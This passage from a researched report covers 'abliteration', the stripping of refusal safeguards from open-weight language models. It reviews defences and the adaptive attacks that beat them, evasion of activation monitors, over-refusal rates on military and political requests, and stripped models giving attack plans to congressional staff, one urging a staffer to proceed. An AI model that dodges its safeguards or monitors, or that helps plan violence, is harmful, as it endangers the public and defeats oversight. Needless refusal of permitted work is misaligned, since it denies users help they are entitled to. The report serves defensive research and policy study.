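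The claim itself is the hardest thing to withhold. Once people know that one direction controls refusal, they know where to look and that the search is worthwhile. A paper that concealed this would have had no finding to report, so the choice for this result was mostly between publishing and not publishing, with some room to publish the finding but make the method less convenient to use.

### When does publication favour defenders?

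In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), the AI governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe give a general account of what determines whether publishing research helps people misuse a technology more than it helps others prevent the misuse. Attackers gain more from publication if they would not have obtained the knowledge otherwise and are able to use it. The same is true of defenders, but defenders also depend on someone working to find a solution, on an effective solution existing, and on that solution reaching the systems that need protecting.

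Shevlane and Dafoe were worried that AI researchers had borrowed their habits from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defence. A researcher who finds a hole in a web browser usually tells the company privately and publishes once it has had time to write a fix. Most users then receive the fix in an update, so attackers learn about a hole that is already closing. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that other fields may lack a fix, or a way to distribute one, and that researchers can't assume AI research resembles software.

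The refusal direction fits their warning closely. Determined attackers gained little, because they could already remove safeguards by retraining a model. Casual users gained more, because the method was simple enough for them to apply, at least after others had written programs for it. Most of these users aren't attackers in the ordinary sense, since many want stripped models for fiction, erotic role-play or security work. But the easier method also helps the minority who want to commit fraud.

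On the defenders' side, the final condition fails for models that were already public, because developers can't repair copies that people have downloaded. Advance notice would have let Meta and Google change only their next models, if they had known how. People who might be harmed by a stripped model also gained little from publication. A bank that wants to stop phishing needs to know that criminals can now write fluent messages in large numbers, but it could have learned this from ordinary chatbots without knowing which direction controls refusal.

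For those 13 models, therefore, publication helped people who wanted to remove safeguards more than people who wanted to keep them. It gave little help to anyone prepared to retrain a model and more to everyone else. Secrecy would also have done harm, because developers would have kept releasing models with a weakness that Zou's team and others were close to describing, and outside researchers could not have worked on a defence without knowing about it.

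The balance is different for models that developers had not yet released in 2024. A company can change how it trains a model until it publishes the weights, so a defence can be built into future models, though not old ones. Researchers still have to work on the problem and find a defence that is effective. Publication clearly attracted such work, and one of Nanda's favourite follow-ups is a paper from Meta on guarding against the technique. Whether the finding ultimately helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on whether this work can produce a model that keeps its refusals when someone who has the weights and knows about the defence tries to remove them.

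## Did the finding help anyone build stronger safeguards?

It did, but the safeguards are weaker than their first results suggested. Several teams have published defences against abliteration, and the best made the standard attack fail nearly every time. Attackers who adjusted to a defence, or who retrained the model instead, usually got past it. Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training text has held up better, but that helps only with harms that depend on specialised knowledge.

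### Training refusals that survive ablation

Ordinary safety fine-tuning rewards a model for refusing while its activations are intact, so the model isn't penalized for relying on a single direction. Meta's refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT, 2024) suppresses the refusal direction during training. A model that depends on the direction then fails to refuse, and the training corrects it until it can refuse without the direction. DeepRefusal (2025) similarly ablates refusal directions during fine-tuning, which forces the model to rebuild its refusals, as Russinovich (2026) explains in *Fool's Gold*.

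In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested a public ReFAT version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Before any attack, the ordinary model complied with 3.8% of plainly worded harmful requests and the ReFAT version with none. After standard ablation, the ordinary model complied with 85.1% and the ReFAT version with 4.4%. ReFAT lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, by less than one percentage point, but it led to many more needless refusals. Of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, the ordinary model properly answered 94.8% and the ReFAT version 60.4%, so some of the ReFAT version's resistance probably came from refusing anything that looked suspicious.

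ReFAT also worked much better on some models than on others. Muhamed and colleagues applied it to five more models. After ablation, Yi, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 complied with under 10% of harmful requests, but Mistral and GLM-4 complied with more than half. They did not test DeepRefusal.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) describes Extended Refusal, a method that trains models to give longer refusals. Chat models usually refuse in one or two stock sentences, and the researchers suspected that this uniformity concentrates the refusal signal in one place. They had GPT-4o write long refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal opens with a neutral overview of the topic, then declines, then gives a moral reason. They fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary answers.

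All three models refused every one of 550 harmful questions before the attack. After it, the defended version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights still refused 92.7%, compared with 20.7% for the ordinary version. The defended versions of two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion weights, refused 90.9% and 96.7%, compared with about 15% and 14% for the ordinary versions. The defence lowered each model's MMLU score by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

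These refusal figures are probably a little high. The main score came from a language model that labelled answers safe or unsafe, so a garbled answer could count as a refusal. Under attack, only 89.1% of the modified Llama model's answers were coherent, compared with 100% for the ordinary Llama model.

The researchers' explanation is also less well supported than the result. They measured the distance between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, and argue that the defended models keep refusing because ablation shrinks this distance less. But distance alone can't determine whether a model refuses, because after the attack the ordinary Llama model had a distance of 83 and had mostly stopped refusing, while the defended one had a distance of only 61 and still refused nearly everything.

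### Hiding the direction

Someone who wants to ablate a refusal direction has to find it first. A second group of defences therefore tries to spoil the search.

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights so that certain layers write a small random pattern, an "alias", in place of the usual refusal signal. He then adjusts later layers to treat the alias as the signal it replaced. He reports a refusal score on which higher numbers mean more refusal, and which is not a percentage:

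| Model | Version | Before attack | After attack | MMLU | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 10.0 | 5.7 | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | With aliases | 10.2 | 7.8 | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary | 7.1 | −16.0 | 74.1% | 56.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | With aliases | 7.2 | −1.3 | 69.3% | 33.6% |

The Llama result is little help in judging the defence, because the attack barely worked on the ordinary model either. Muhamed and colleagues got the same model to comply with 85% of harmful requests after ablation, so Truong's version of the attack was probably weak. On Gemma, the attack clearly worked and the aliases made it less effective, but the model's arithmetic score fell by two fifths.

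Muhamed and colleagues propose Decoy Direction Optimization, which leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a stronger one. When a request is harmful, a few rarely used parts of the network write a large signal that has no role in refusal. Anyone who compares average activations then finds mostly this decoy, and ablating it leaves much of the real mechanism intact. On Llama 3, the defence cut compliance after standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8% and lowered the MMLU score by 1.3 points. On five other models, compliance fell from at least 66% to 8% or less. Decoys pointing in random directions left compliance at 72.3%, so almost all of the protection comes from optimising their directions. One run takes about two minutes on a single data-centre chip, whereas the rival defences took one to fifteen hours to train.

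INSEP, from a team at the bank J.P. Morgan Chase, tries to leave nothing to find. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, measure how well the refusal direction separates the two kinds of request:

$$d = \frac{(m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{v_{\text{harmful}} + v_{\text{harmless}}}$$

Here each $m$ is the average position of one kind of request along the direction, and each $v$ is the variance, which measures how widely the requests spread around that average. If the averages are 4 and 0 and both variances are 1, then $d$ is 16 / 2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 2.1 and 1.9 and leaves the variances at 1, $d$ falls to 0.02. Dividing by the variances means that training can't lower $d$ just by shrinking all the activations. If they shrank to a tenth of their original size, $d$ would still be 8.

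A model that couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones couldn't refuse selectively, so INSEP also trains the model to keep its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. The model has to represent the difference in some form that standard ablation does not remove, which is plausible given the evidence for several independent refusal directions.

### Comparing seven defences

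The teams' results are hard to compare because each team chose its own models and measures. Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six earlier defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. They also checked whether the models still gave useful answers. Their score multiplies the share of harm avoided, the worst of three measures of answer quality, and the share of the original MMLU score that the model keeps.

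The results for refusal aliases on a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights show why the extra checks matter. Average harm under attack was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than INSEP's 0.08. But the model gave direct answers only 53% of the time and kept 85% of its MMLU score, so its overall score was 0.42 (0.94 × 0.53 × 0.85), below the 0.47 it scored with no defence.

| Defence | Designed against ablation? | Average score | Models on which it scored below no defence |
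|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | Yes | 0.799 | 0 of 8 |
| Representation rerouting | No | 0.563 | 3 of 8 |
| ART | Yes | 0.556 | 2 of 8 |
| Latent adversarial training | No | 0.517 | 2 of 8 |
| Booster | No | 0.474 | 3 of 8 |
| None | | 0.469 | |
| ReFAT | Yes | 0.391 | 5 of 8 |
| Refusal aliases | Yes | 0.378 | 4 of 7 |

ReFAT and refusal aliases, both designed to resist ablation, scored worse on average than the unmodified model. ART, which also trains against simulated ablation, did no better than representation rerouting, a general method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful requests. Knowing about the refusal direction evidently didn't guarantee a better defence.

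ReFAT's poor result seems to contradict the 4.4% that Muhamed and colleagues measured, but they can both be right. Muhamed and colleagues used a released Llama 3 model, whereas Brugere and colleagues retrained every defence with its published default settings, on models its inventors may never have tuned it for. Together, the results suggest that ReFAT needs careful adjustment for each new model.

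INSEP's lead is large, but its inventors designed the comparison. Of the seven methods, only INSEP trains against the kind of attack used in one of the five tests. Without that attack, average harm on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model is still 0.09 for INSEP and 0.36 for ART, so it doesn't explain the gap. The team also tuned several of the rival methods on the same model, and the best of them scored 0.763, just below INSEP's score of 0.776 against its single worst attack.

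### Letting refusal fail

Fool's Gold assumes that the attacker will remove the refusals. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft trains a model so that, once altered, it gives fluent but wrong answers to requests about chemical and biological hazards. The released model should behave normally for everyone else.

An experiment with a harmless marker phrase shows that training can tie a behaviour to the ablated state. Russinovich trained Qwen3 14B to produce the phrase while a simulated ablation was switched on. The finished model produced it in 0.55% of its answers before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training, the rate fell from 78.31% before the attack to 0.14% afterwards.

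He tried the full defence on eight models. Seven met the standards he had set in advance, which were to refuse at least 85% of hazardous requests before any attack and lose no more than 2 points in arithmetic. Qwen3 14B refused all of the requests and lost no points. When he altered those seven models, between 51% and 90% of their answers to hazardous requests contained a "fatal flaw", meaning that the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. Altered models also make mistakes without the defence, so the increase is more informative than the total. For Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights, the share of flawed answers rose from 2% to 86%. The increase was smaller for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which started at 45% and rose to 73%.

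A flawed answer prevents misuse only if the attacker can't correct it. In a test of only 24 requests per model, a more persistent attack recovered a fully usable procedure for two requests (8.3%) on Qwen3 14B, six (25%) on Gemma 4 and 15 (62.5%) on a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights.

False instructions can also injure the person following them or people nearby. Russinovich acknowledges that using the method safely would require closer control over what the false answers contain. The method doesn't prevent harms such as phishing, which don't depend on technical accuracy.

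### Adaptive attacks

A developer must fix a model's weights before releasing it. Attackers can then study those weights for as long as they like, try many changes and keep whichever works. A test with one fixed attack covers only a first attempt, and it overstates the strength of any defence trained against a simulation of that same attack. Researchers therefore also use *adaptive attacks*, which they redesign using what they know about the defence.

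Muhamed and colleagues did this to their own method and three others on Llama 3:

| Defence | Compliance after standard ablation | Highest compliance under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% |
| Decoy Direction Optimization | 1.8% | 65% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 75% |

The 65% figure is for a variant with more varied decoys, so that row does not compare exactly the same model. Even so, the ranking of defences nearly reverses between the fixed and adaptive attacks. Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, did best against the fixed attack and worst against the adaptive one, so the middle column would have been a poor guide to choosing a defence.

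The defences still made the attacked models less useful, because the models complied more often but became noticeably worse at conversation. On a conversation test scored out of 10, the decoy-defended model scored 5.82 by the end of the adaptive attack and the ReFAT model scored 4.01, compared with 7.89 for the ordinary model before any attack.

Brugere and colleagues let their attackers adjust somewhat to each defended model, which makes INSEP's results more convincing than a single fixed test would. But they did not test an attacker who optimises directly against the defence. Most of the attackers' prompts also overlapped with INSEP's training data, although the defence held up against one attacker whose prompts were entirely separate. The evidence for Extended Refusal is weaker because its inventors tried only one kind of attack.

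Defences against retraining have a similar record. Their inventors often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but outside testers typically break them within several hundred, according to a review by Casper and colleagues cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

### The 21-model study

In *TamperBench*, a study by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, researchers altered all 21 open-weight models they tested. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* calls them 21 of the most popular models. That description is loose, because five are research versions of one Llama 3 model with added defences, and several others are base models, which have no safety fine-tuning to remove.

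Hossain and colleagues used nine attacks and scored the altered models' answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They set aside any attack that lowered a model's score on a knowledge test by more than a tenth. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the most effective remaining attack, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave similar or higher scores. The change was not always large, since one Mistral model scored 0.64 before any attack.

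The study is weak evidence about abliteration, because none of its nine attacks ablated the refusal direction. But eight of them involved further training, and an attacker who can't abliterate a defended model can retrain it instead. The ReFAT version of Llama 3 was among the 21 and failed along with the rest. INSEP's inventors did not test retraining, and Muhamed and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who doesn't retrain.

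The most resistant of the five defended models, built with a method called TAR, had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended original. Even before any attack, its accuracy on the knowledge test had dropped from about 45% to 18%, so most people wouldn't want to use it.

Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences on three models, and none withstood attacks at full strength. Results were better against a much weaker attack. When tuned for that attack, Booster cut one Qwen3 model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. A defence like this might protect a company that retrains a model on its own data and accidentally includes a few harmful examples. Hossain said in the university's statement that the available defences "don't yet appear strong enough" to guarantee that a released model stays safe.

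### Leaving dangerous material out

All the defences so far leave dangerous knowledge in the model and are meant to stop people from getting it out. A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that someone who strips the model's refusals can get little dangerous information from it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some of them on filtered text. Their filter first looked for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. In one version, it dropped every document with two or more such terms, about 8% of the pretraining text. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put back those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

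The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons and showed no loss on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what the post-training defences in the same study withstood. Retraining on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid circuit breakers.

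An attacker can't simply reconnect knowledge that a filtered model never had. Somebody has to find the missing material and pay for the training.

However, O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions using a relevant passage supplied to it. Adding circuit breakers helped, but no defense they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text. They point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model. This is reassuring about single facts, but less so about a long project in which a capable model would have to combine many of them.

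Later work suggests that filtering training data can become a stronger safeguard, though not a permanent one. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises a study of language models with up to 1.8 billion weights, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. It also describes Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Other researchers later retrained Evo 2 on the omitted genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities.

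Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training that suppresses the unwanted subject during pretraining. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much retraining data a model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion weights, a model trained with both methods needed over 20 times as much data as one trained with filtering alone. The experiment measured text prediction, so we can't infer from it how useful the retrained model would be to someone planning harm.

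Filtering training data cannot help with models that are already trained, and it suits only some dangers. A filter can recognise the specialised texts needed to make biological weapons, but fraud depends mostly on fluent writing, which no developer would remove. Filtering also owes little to the refusal finding, because developers can do it without knowing where a model represents refusal. But the finding strengthened the case for filtering by showing how little protection refusal gives once a model's weights are public.

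### Gains for closed models

Outsiders can't ablate a closed model, but its developer can still use what researchers have learned about refusal, and some of those uses are unrelated to tampering.

Muhamed and colleagues reduced needless refusals in their defended Llama model by computing a direction from harmless requests it wrongly refused and removing that direction. The model then properly answered 99.2% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 91.6% and above the ordinary model's 94.8%. Compliance after standard ablation stayed very low, at 1.0%. The repair separated warranted from unwarranted refusals much more cleanly than the directions that Joad and colleagues added, though the evidence comes from one model and one test.

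Some defences against ablation also help against jailbreaks, which do threaten closed models. With decoys and this repair, attacks that search automatically for adversarial suffixes succeeded 0.4% of the time, compared with 27.7% on the ordinary model. Requests that another model had reworded to be more persuasive still succeeded 36.3% of the time, down from 55.1%. ReFAT did not help against suffix attacks in the same tests, where they succeeded 30.6% of the time.

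A developer can also monitor activations while a closed model runs. Some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues identified largely intact, so a monitor that reads this signal could catch some requests that the model fails to refuse. The developer could then block the answer or have someone review it. But Luke Bailey and colleagues have shown that activations can change enough to evade such a monitor while the model behaves as before. Users of a closed model would find this harder than people who have the weights, because they can't see the activations they are trying to disguise.

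O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that the developer of a closed model could filter sensitive biology out of the training data, then give verified researchers a version connected to a database of the missing material. This would work because filtered models can still use whatever text someone supplies, which is a weakness when the models are public.

### Have defenders caught up?

The finding has not led to reliably stronger safeguards for open-weight models. The defences work best against casual users, who gained most from publication. After Weidmann's popular program was used on them, the ordinary Llama 3 model complied with 88.7% of harmful requests and the decoy-defended one with 18%. In tests by Brugere and colleagues, INSEP cut the harm score under the same program from 0.85 to 0.17 on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. ReFAT made almost no difference, as Llama 3 still complied with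 85.3% of requests.

This protection is less useful than it looks from the numbers, because casual users can still download a version that someone else has stripped by retraining. A defence that stops nine people in ten might delay the first stripped version of a popular model by days or weeks, and could protect obscure models better.

Several of the defences also fail if the undefended weights are public. Truong and Russinovich both say this of their methods, and Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has no clean copy. Nearly all the experiments used well-known models whose original weights anyone can download, so they show what a developer could have done before release. None of these papers describes a major developer releasing a new model with one of these defences against abliteration built in. A better test would be to release a capable model with such a defence, keep the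 undefended weights private, and record how long a working stripped version takes to appear.

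## How have states and armed forces responded?

Developers can't yet publish a model whose refusals are reliably protected from tampering, so governments have to deal with versions whose refusals have been removed. They don't all want the same thing. Members of the US Congress have watched abliterated models plan attacks, while a company that builds models for soldiers has abliterated one of its models so that it would answer more of their questions. On political subjects, China requires refusals that most democracies would regard as censorship.

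### Refusals that soldiers don't want

A chatbot that won't discuss terrorist tactics with the public may also refuse a soldier who has to defend against them. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. US Army veterans, one of them with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that they considered realistic and common in military work but likely to draw a refusal. Of the 31 general-purpose models tested, 23 refused more than half of the questions. The table gives a selection.

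| Model | Developer | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | Alibaba | 28.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT 5.2 | OpenAI | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 1.8% | 98.2% |

The remaining replies were evasive, blank or admissions that the model lacked the information. R1, a Chinese model, answered more of the American veterans' questions than any other general-purpose model.

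The veterans chose questions that they expected models to refuse, so these rates don't show how often a soldier would meet a refusal in ordinary use. The rates also depend heavily on wording. When other models wrote 1,500 variations of the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 29.2% of them. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable. They haven't released the veterans' questions, so outsiders can't judge how many a cautious developer would have good reason to refuse.

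EdgeRunner had built one of its military models on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and it refused nearly as often as the original, answering 3.0% of the questions. After the researchers abliterated it, it answered 69.5%, and its scores on other military tests fell by an average of 2%. On the general tests, its arithmetic score did not change, but its TruthfulQA score fell by 13%. Arditi and colleagues had also found that truthfulness scores fell more than arithmetic scores.

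Removing more of the refusals reduced accuracy much further. A version that answered 93% of the veterans' questions scored 14% lower on the military tests on average. Its scores fell by 28% on personnel matters and 24% on the C-130 transport aircraft, but only 4% on cybersecurity. When the researchers tried to remove still more refusals, the model became even less accurate and answered fewer of the veterans' questions. A hobbyist may not mind such losses, but a mechanic who gets a confident wrong answer about an aircraft could endanger its crew.

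FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that abliteration is a stopgap, and that developers should post-train a military model without safety data that teaches it to refuse such questions. Their results suggest an easier option, which is to start from a more permissive model. Another EdgeRunner model, built on one from the French company Mistral, answered 63.7% of the questions without being abliterated, almost as many as abliteration achieved.

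The researchers would remove only the refusals that prevent soldiers from carrying out a mission. They write that the resulting models need strong security and should be kept away from children. An army can reasonably remove these refusals because it knows who its users are and can decide which of them may ask about explosives, whereas a public chatbot has to judge from the request alone.

### One state's safeguard, another's censorship

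Since August 2023, China's rules for public AI services have required the services' output to uphold "core socialist values". In February 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that sets target refusal rates. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The forbidden content includes incitement to terrorism, which almost any government would want a model to refuse, and incitement to subvert state power, which in practice can cover peaceful criticism. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't meet the targets by refusing all political questions.

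Some of the effects of this training remain in the weights that users download. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay that argues for American restrictions on Chinese models, reports that a Chinese model running on someone's own hardware still denies the Tiananmen Square massacre and presents Beijing's territorial claims as settled. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, has found that this alignment with Beijing's positions grows stronger with each new Chinese model.

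Developers outside China have tried to undo this censorship. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Retraining suits this purpose better than ablating the refusal direction, because a censored model can give false answers as well as refuse. Ablation might get a model to discuss Tiananmen, but it would not correct false statements in the answer.

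Ablation is also a poor way to remove only political refusals. In Joad and colleagues' tests, ablating one direction removed nearly all safety refusals, so someone who ablates the refusal direction in a Chinese model to ask about Taiwan will probably end up with a model that also helps with phishing.

American models also refuse some political requests. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Board asked them for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, they refused 34% of the requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about countries that permit it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a protest flyer against the King of Thailand and cited the Thai law against insulting the monarchy, although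 the request came from Australia and went to servers mostly in the United States.

The Board can't tell whether developers intended this. Models might have learned it from their training text or as a side effect of training meant to prevent something else. The models' explanations are unreliable. Some cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles.

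In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, invited comments on a proposed policy against AI companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the policy's premise speculative and contrasts it with the refusals that the Oversight Board measured. Officials in Washington and Beijing would describe their aims very differently, but both groups are concerned with what models write about politics as well as what models help people do.

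The American and Chinese governments have much more reason to agree about biological weapons. An epidemic could spread back to the country whose model had helped to start it, and neither government gains if a private group acquires such a weapon. Even so, they don't yet set the same limits. CAISI (2026) found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with. This may be because the safeguards are weaker, or partly because the model helps more with legitimate science.

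The two countries could plausibly also agree on fraud, since both have victims. But according to Just Security, a DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Agreement on hacking would be harder, because states also want capable tools for their own operations.

### The demonstration in Congress

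On 22 April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee hosted a closed-door demonstration of stripped models by NCITE, a counter-terrorism research consortium that the Department of Homeland Security supports. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* (Nickel, 2026), a Politico report that the committee republished, describes the demonstration. The models came from the United States and abroad, and the presenters concealed the models' names. In research that NCITE gave to reporters, users asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on the country's 250th anniversary celebrations. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

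Members also typed their own requests. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and said he got an answer in less than three seconds. Gabe Evans of Colorado said the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. Andrew Ogles, who chairs the committee's cyber subcommittee, said anyone could easily obtain most of the tools (NCITE, 2026).

The demonstration was good evidence on that last point but weaker evidence of danger, because a quick and detailed answer may still be wrong. A would-be nuclear terrorist also lacks the material for a bomb, which no chatbot can supply. The kidnapping advice is more troubling, since it can be useful without much technical accuracy.

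The request in that comparison openly stated a wish to harm as many people as possible, which is the kind of request an ordinary model is most likely to refuse. Adam Hadley, who runs the counter-terrorism group Tech Against Terrorism, reports a broader test in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026). His group graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, two of which had been stripped of their safeguards. The models complied 17% of the time when a request stated a harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when the person making the same request claimed to be a researcher. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Stripping makes a large difference, but a smaller one for an attacker who is willing to lie about their purpose.

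Hadley's group also compared the answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar amount of time. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the searches found. This comparison comes closer to measuring real help than anything reported from the demonstration. But the study is a pilot that covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the group's list, and most of the models it tested had not been stripped of safeguards.

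NCITE returned on 1 September with six researchers and eight students for a day of demonstrations open to all of Congress. (NCITE says the April event was for the committee's 33 members, but Nickel reported that it was for all House members.) NCITE (2026) recounts that a congressional staffer got a plan for a terrorist attack from a model and then asked whether to go through with it, and the model replied, "Yes, you should." One exchange can't show how often this happens, but it fits Samuel Hunter's worry about the models' tone. Don Bacon, whose district includes NCITE's headquarters, had not heard of abliterated models before that day.

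### Laws made for other problems

Congress has been considering AI legislation throughout this period, but the main proposals focus on the companies that develop the most capable models. In April, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China opened an investigation into the security risks of using Chinese-developed models, according to the Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). The investigation overlaps with the problem of stripped models, since many of them start as Chinese releases, but it focuses mainly on American companies that use the originals.

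Hadley describes an executive order of 2 June that directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release and a classified process for testing their abilities in cyberattacks. The government asks some companies to allow 30 days for the review, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The article also reports that a House draft from Representative Jay Obernolte would stop states from regulating the development of AI models specifically but let them regulate what happens once a model is in use. A state could probably still impose duties on a company selling access to a stripped model, but not on how the original developer trained it. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), as the draft is known, lists in its contents a report on the security of model weights and open-source software.

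A bill announced in July would go further by letting the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous. The companies would have to build the means to do so. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) connects the bill to an incident involving OpenAI's own models, not to the demonstration. Such an order could work on a closed model, but with an open-weight model it could stop only the developer's own service, not the copies on other people's computers.

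*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Of these two measures, only a power to block a model before release could keep dangerous weights from becoming public at all, and it would still depend on the developer being within American reach.

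European law covers some people who modify models, but its main test hardly applies to abliteration. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a model provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This test suits companies that turn a model into a substantially new one, but removing refusals takes a minute fraction of that computing. Someone who does only this stays far below the threshold, however much the change affects the model's safety. Anyone who builds a service on the modified model may have separate duties, and criminal law still applies to anyone who uses it to commit a crime.

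China's 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public within the country. A company that offered such a service using a model stripped of its political refusals would have trouble complying. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, although other Chinese laws still apply to them. The rules also have little effect on a foreigner who downloads Z.ai's weights and alters them abroad. The Chinese government can therefore require a developer to train refusals into a model, but it can't ensure that the refusals remain once the developer has published the weights.

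### What governments can reach before and after release

A government has most influence over an open-weight model before anyone can download it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, began offering its Kimi K3 model as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

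The test gave defenders some warning, and it shows that governments can examine a model in days. Moonshot still released the weights four days later, since neither government had authority over the company. A rule aimed only at altered models would not have applied either, because K3 would attempt the attack without anyone first removing its safeguards.

Hadley wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before they publish weights, and to report the results. He wasn't aware of any major open-weight release that had included such a test. OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when it retrained gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests and measured what the model could then do in biology and cybersecurity. Measuring what a model can do without its safeguards is probably more useful than testing whether they can be removed. The safeguards of all 21 models in the TamperBench study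 failed, so a rule that refusals must be impossible to remove would block nearly every open-weight release, including many harmless ones, while a rule based on those measurements would block only the dangerous ones. Even so, developers can't test for everything that people will do with a model after release, and testing comes too late for models already in circulation.

CAISI's tests are useful to others only if it publishes the results promptly. The Just Security essay, whose author previously worked on AI at the State Department, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release but that the results went unpublished for months. The essay proposes $60 million a year for regular testing, along with standards that cloud companies and government buyers could adopt before any law required them.

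Once the weights are public, governments can turn to the websites that host them. These sites can limit access to models made specifically for harmful purposes, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, as cited by WXXI News. Five accounts were responsible for most of the downloads in Sokhansanj's collection, so a site could make stripped models noticeably harder for casual users to find by acting against a few large uploaders. That would also take the models away from novelists and security researchers, whom a site can't easily tell from criminals. Existing copies would remain, and people could still strip an intact model themselves or move the files to another site.

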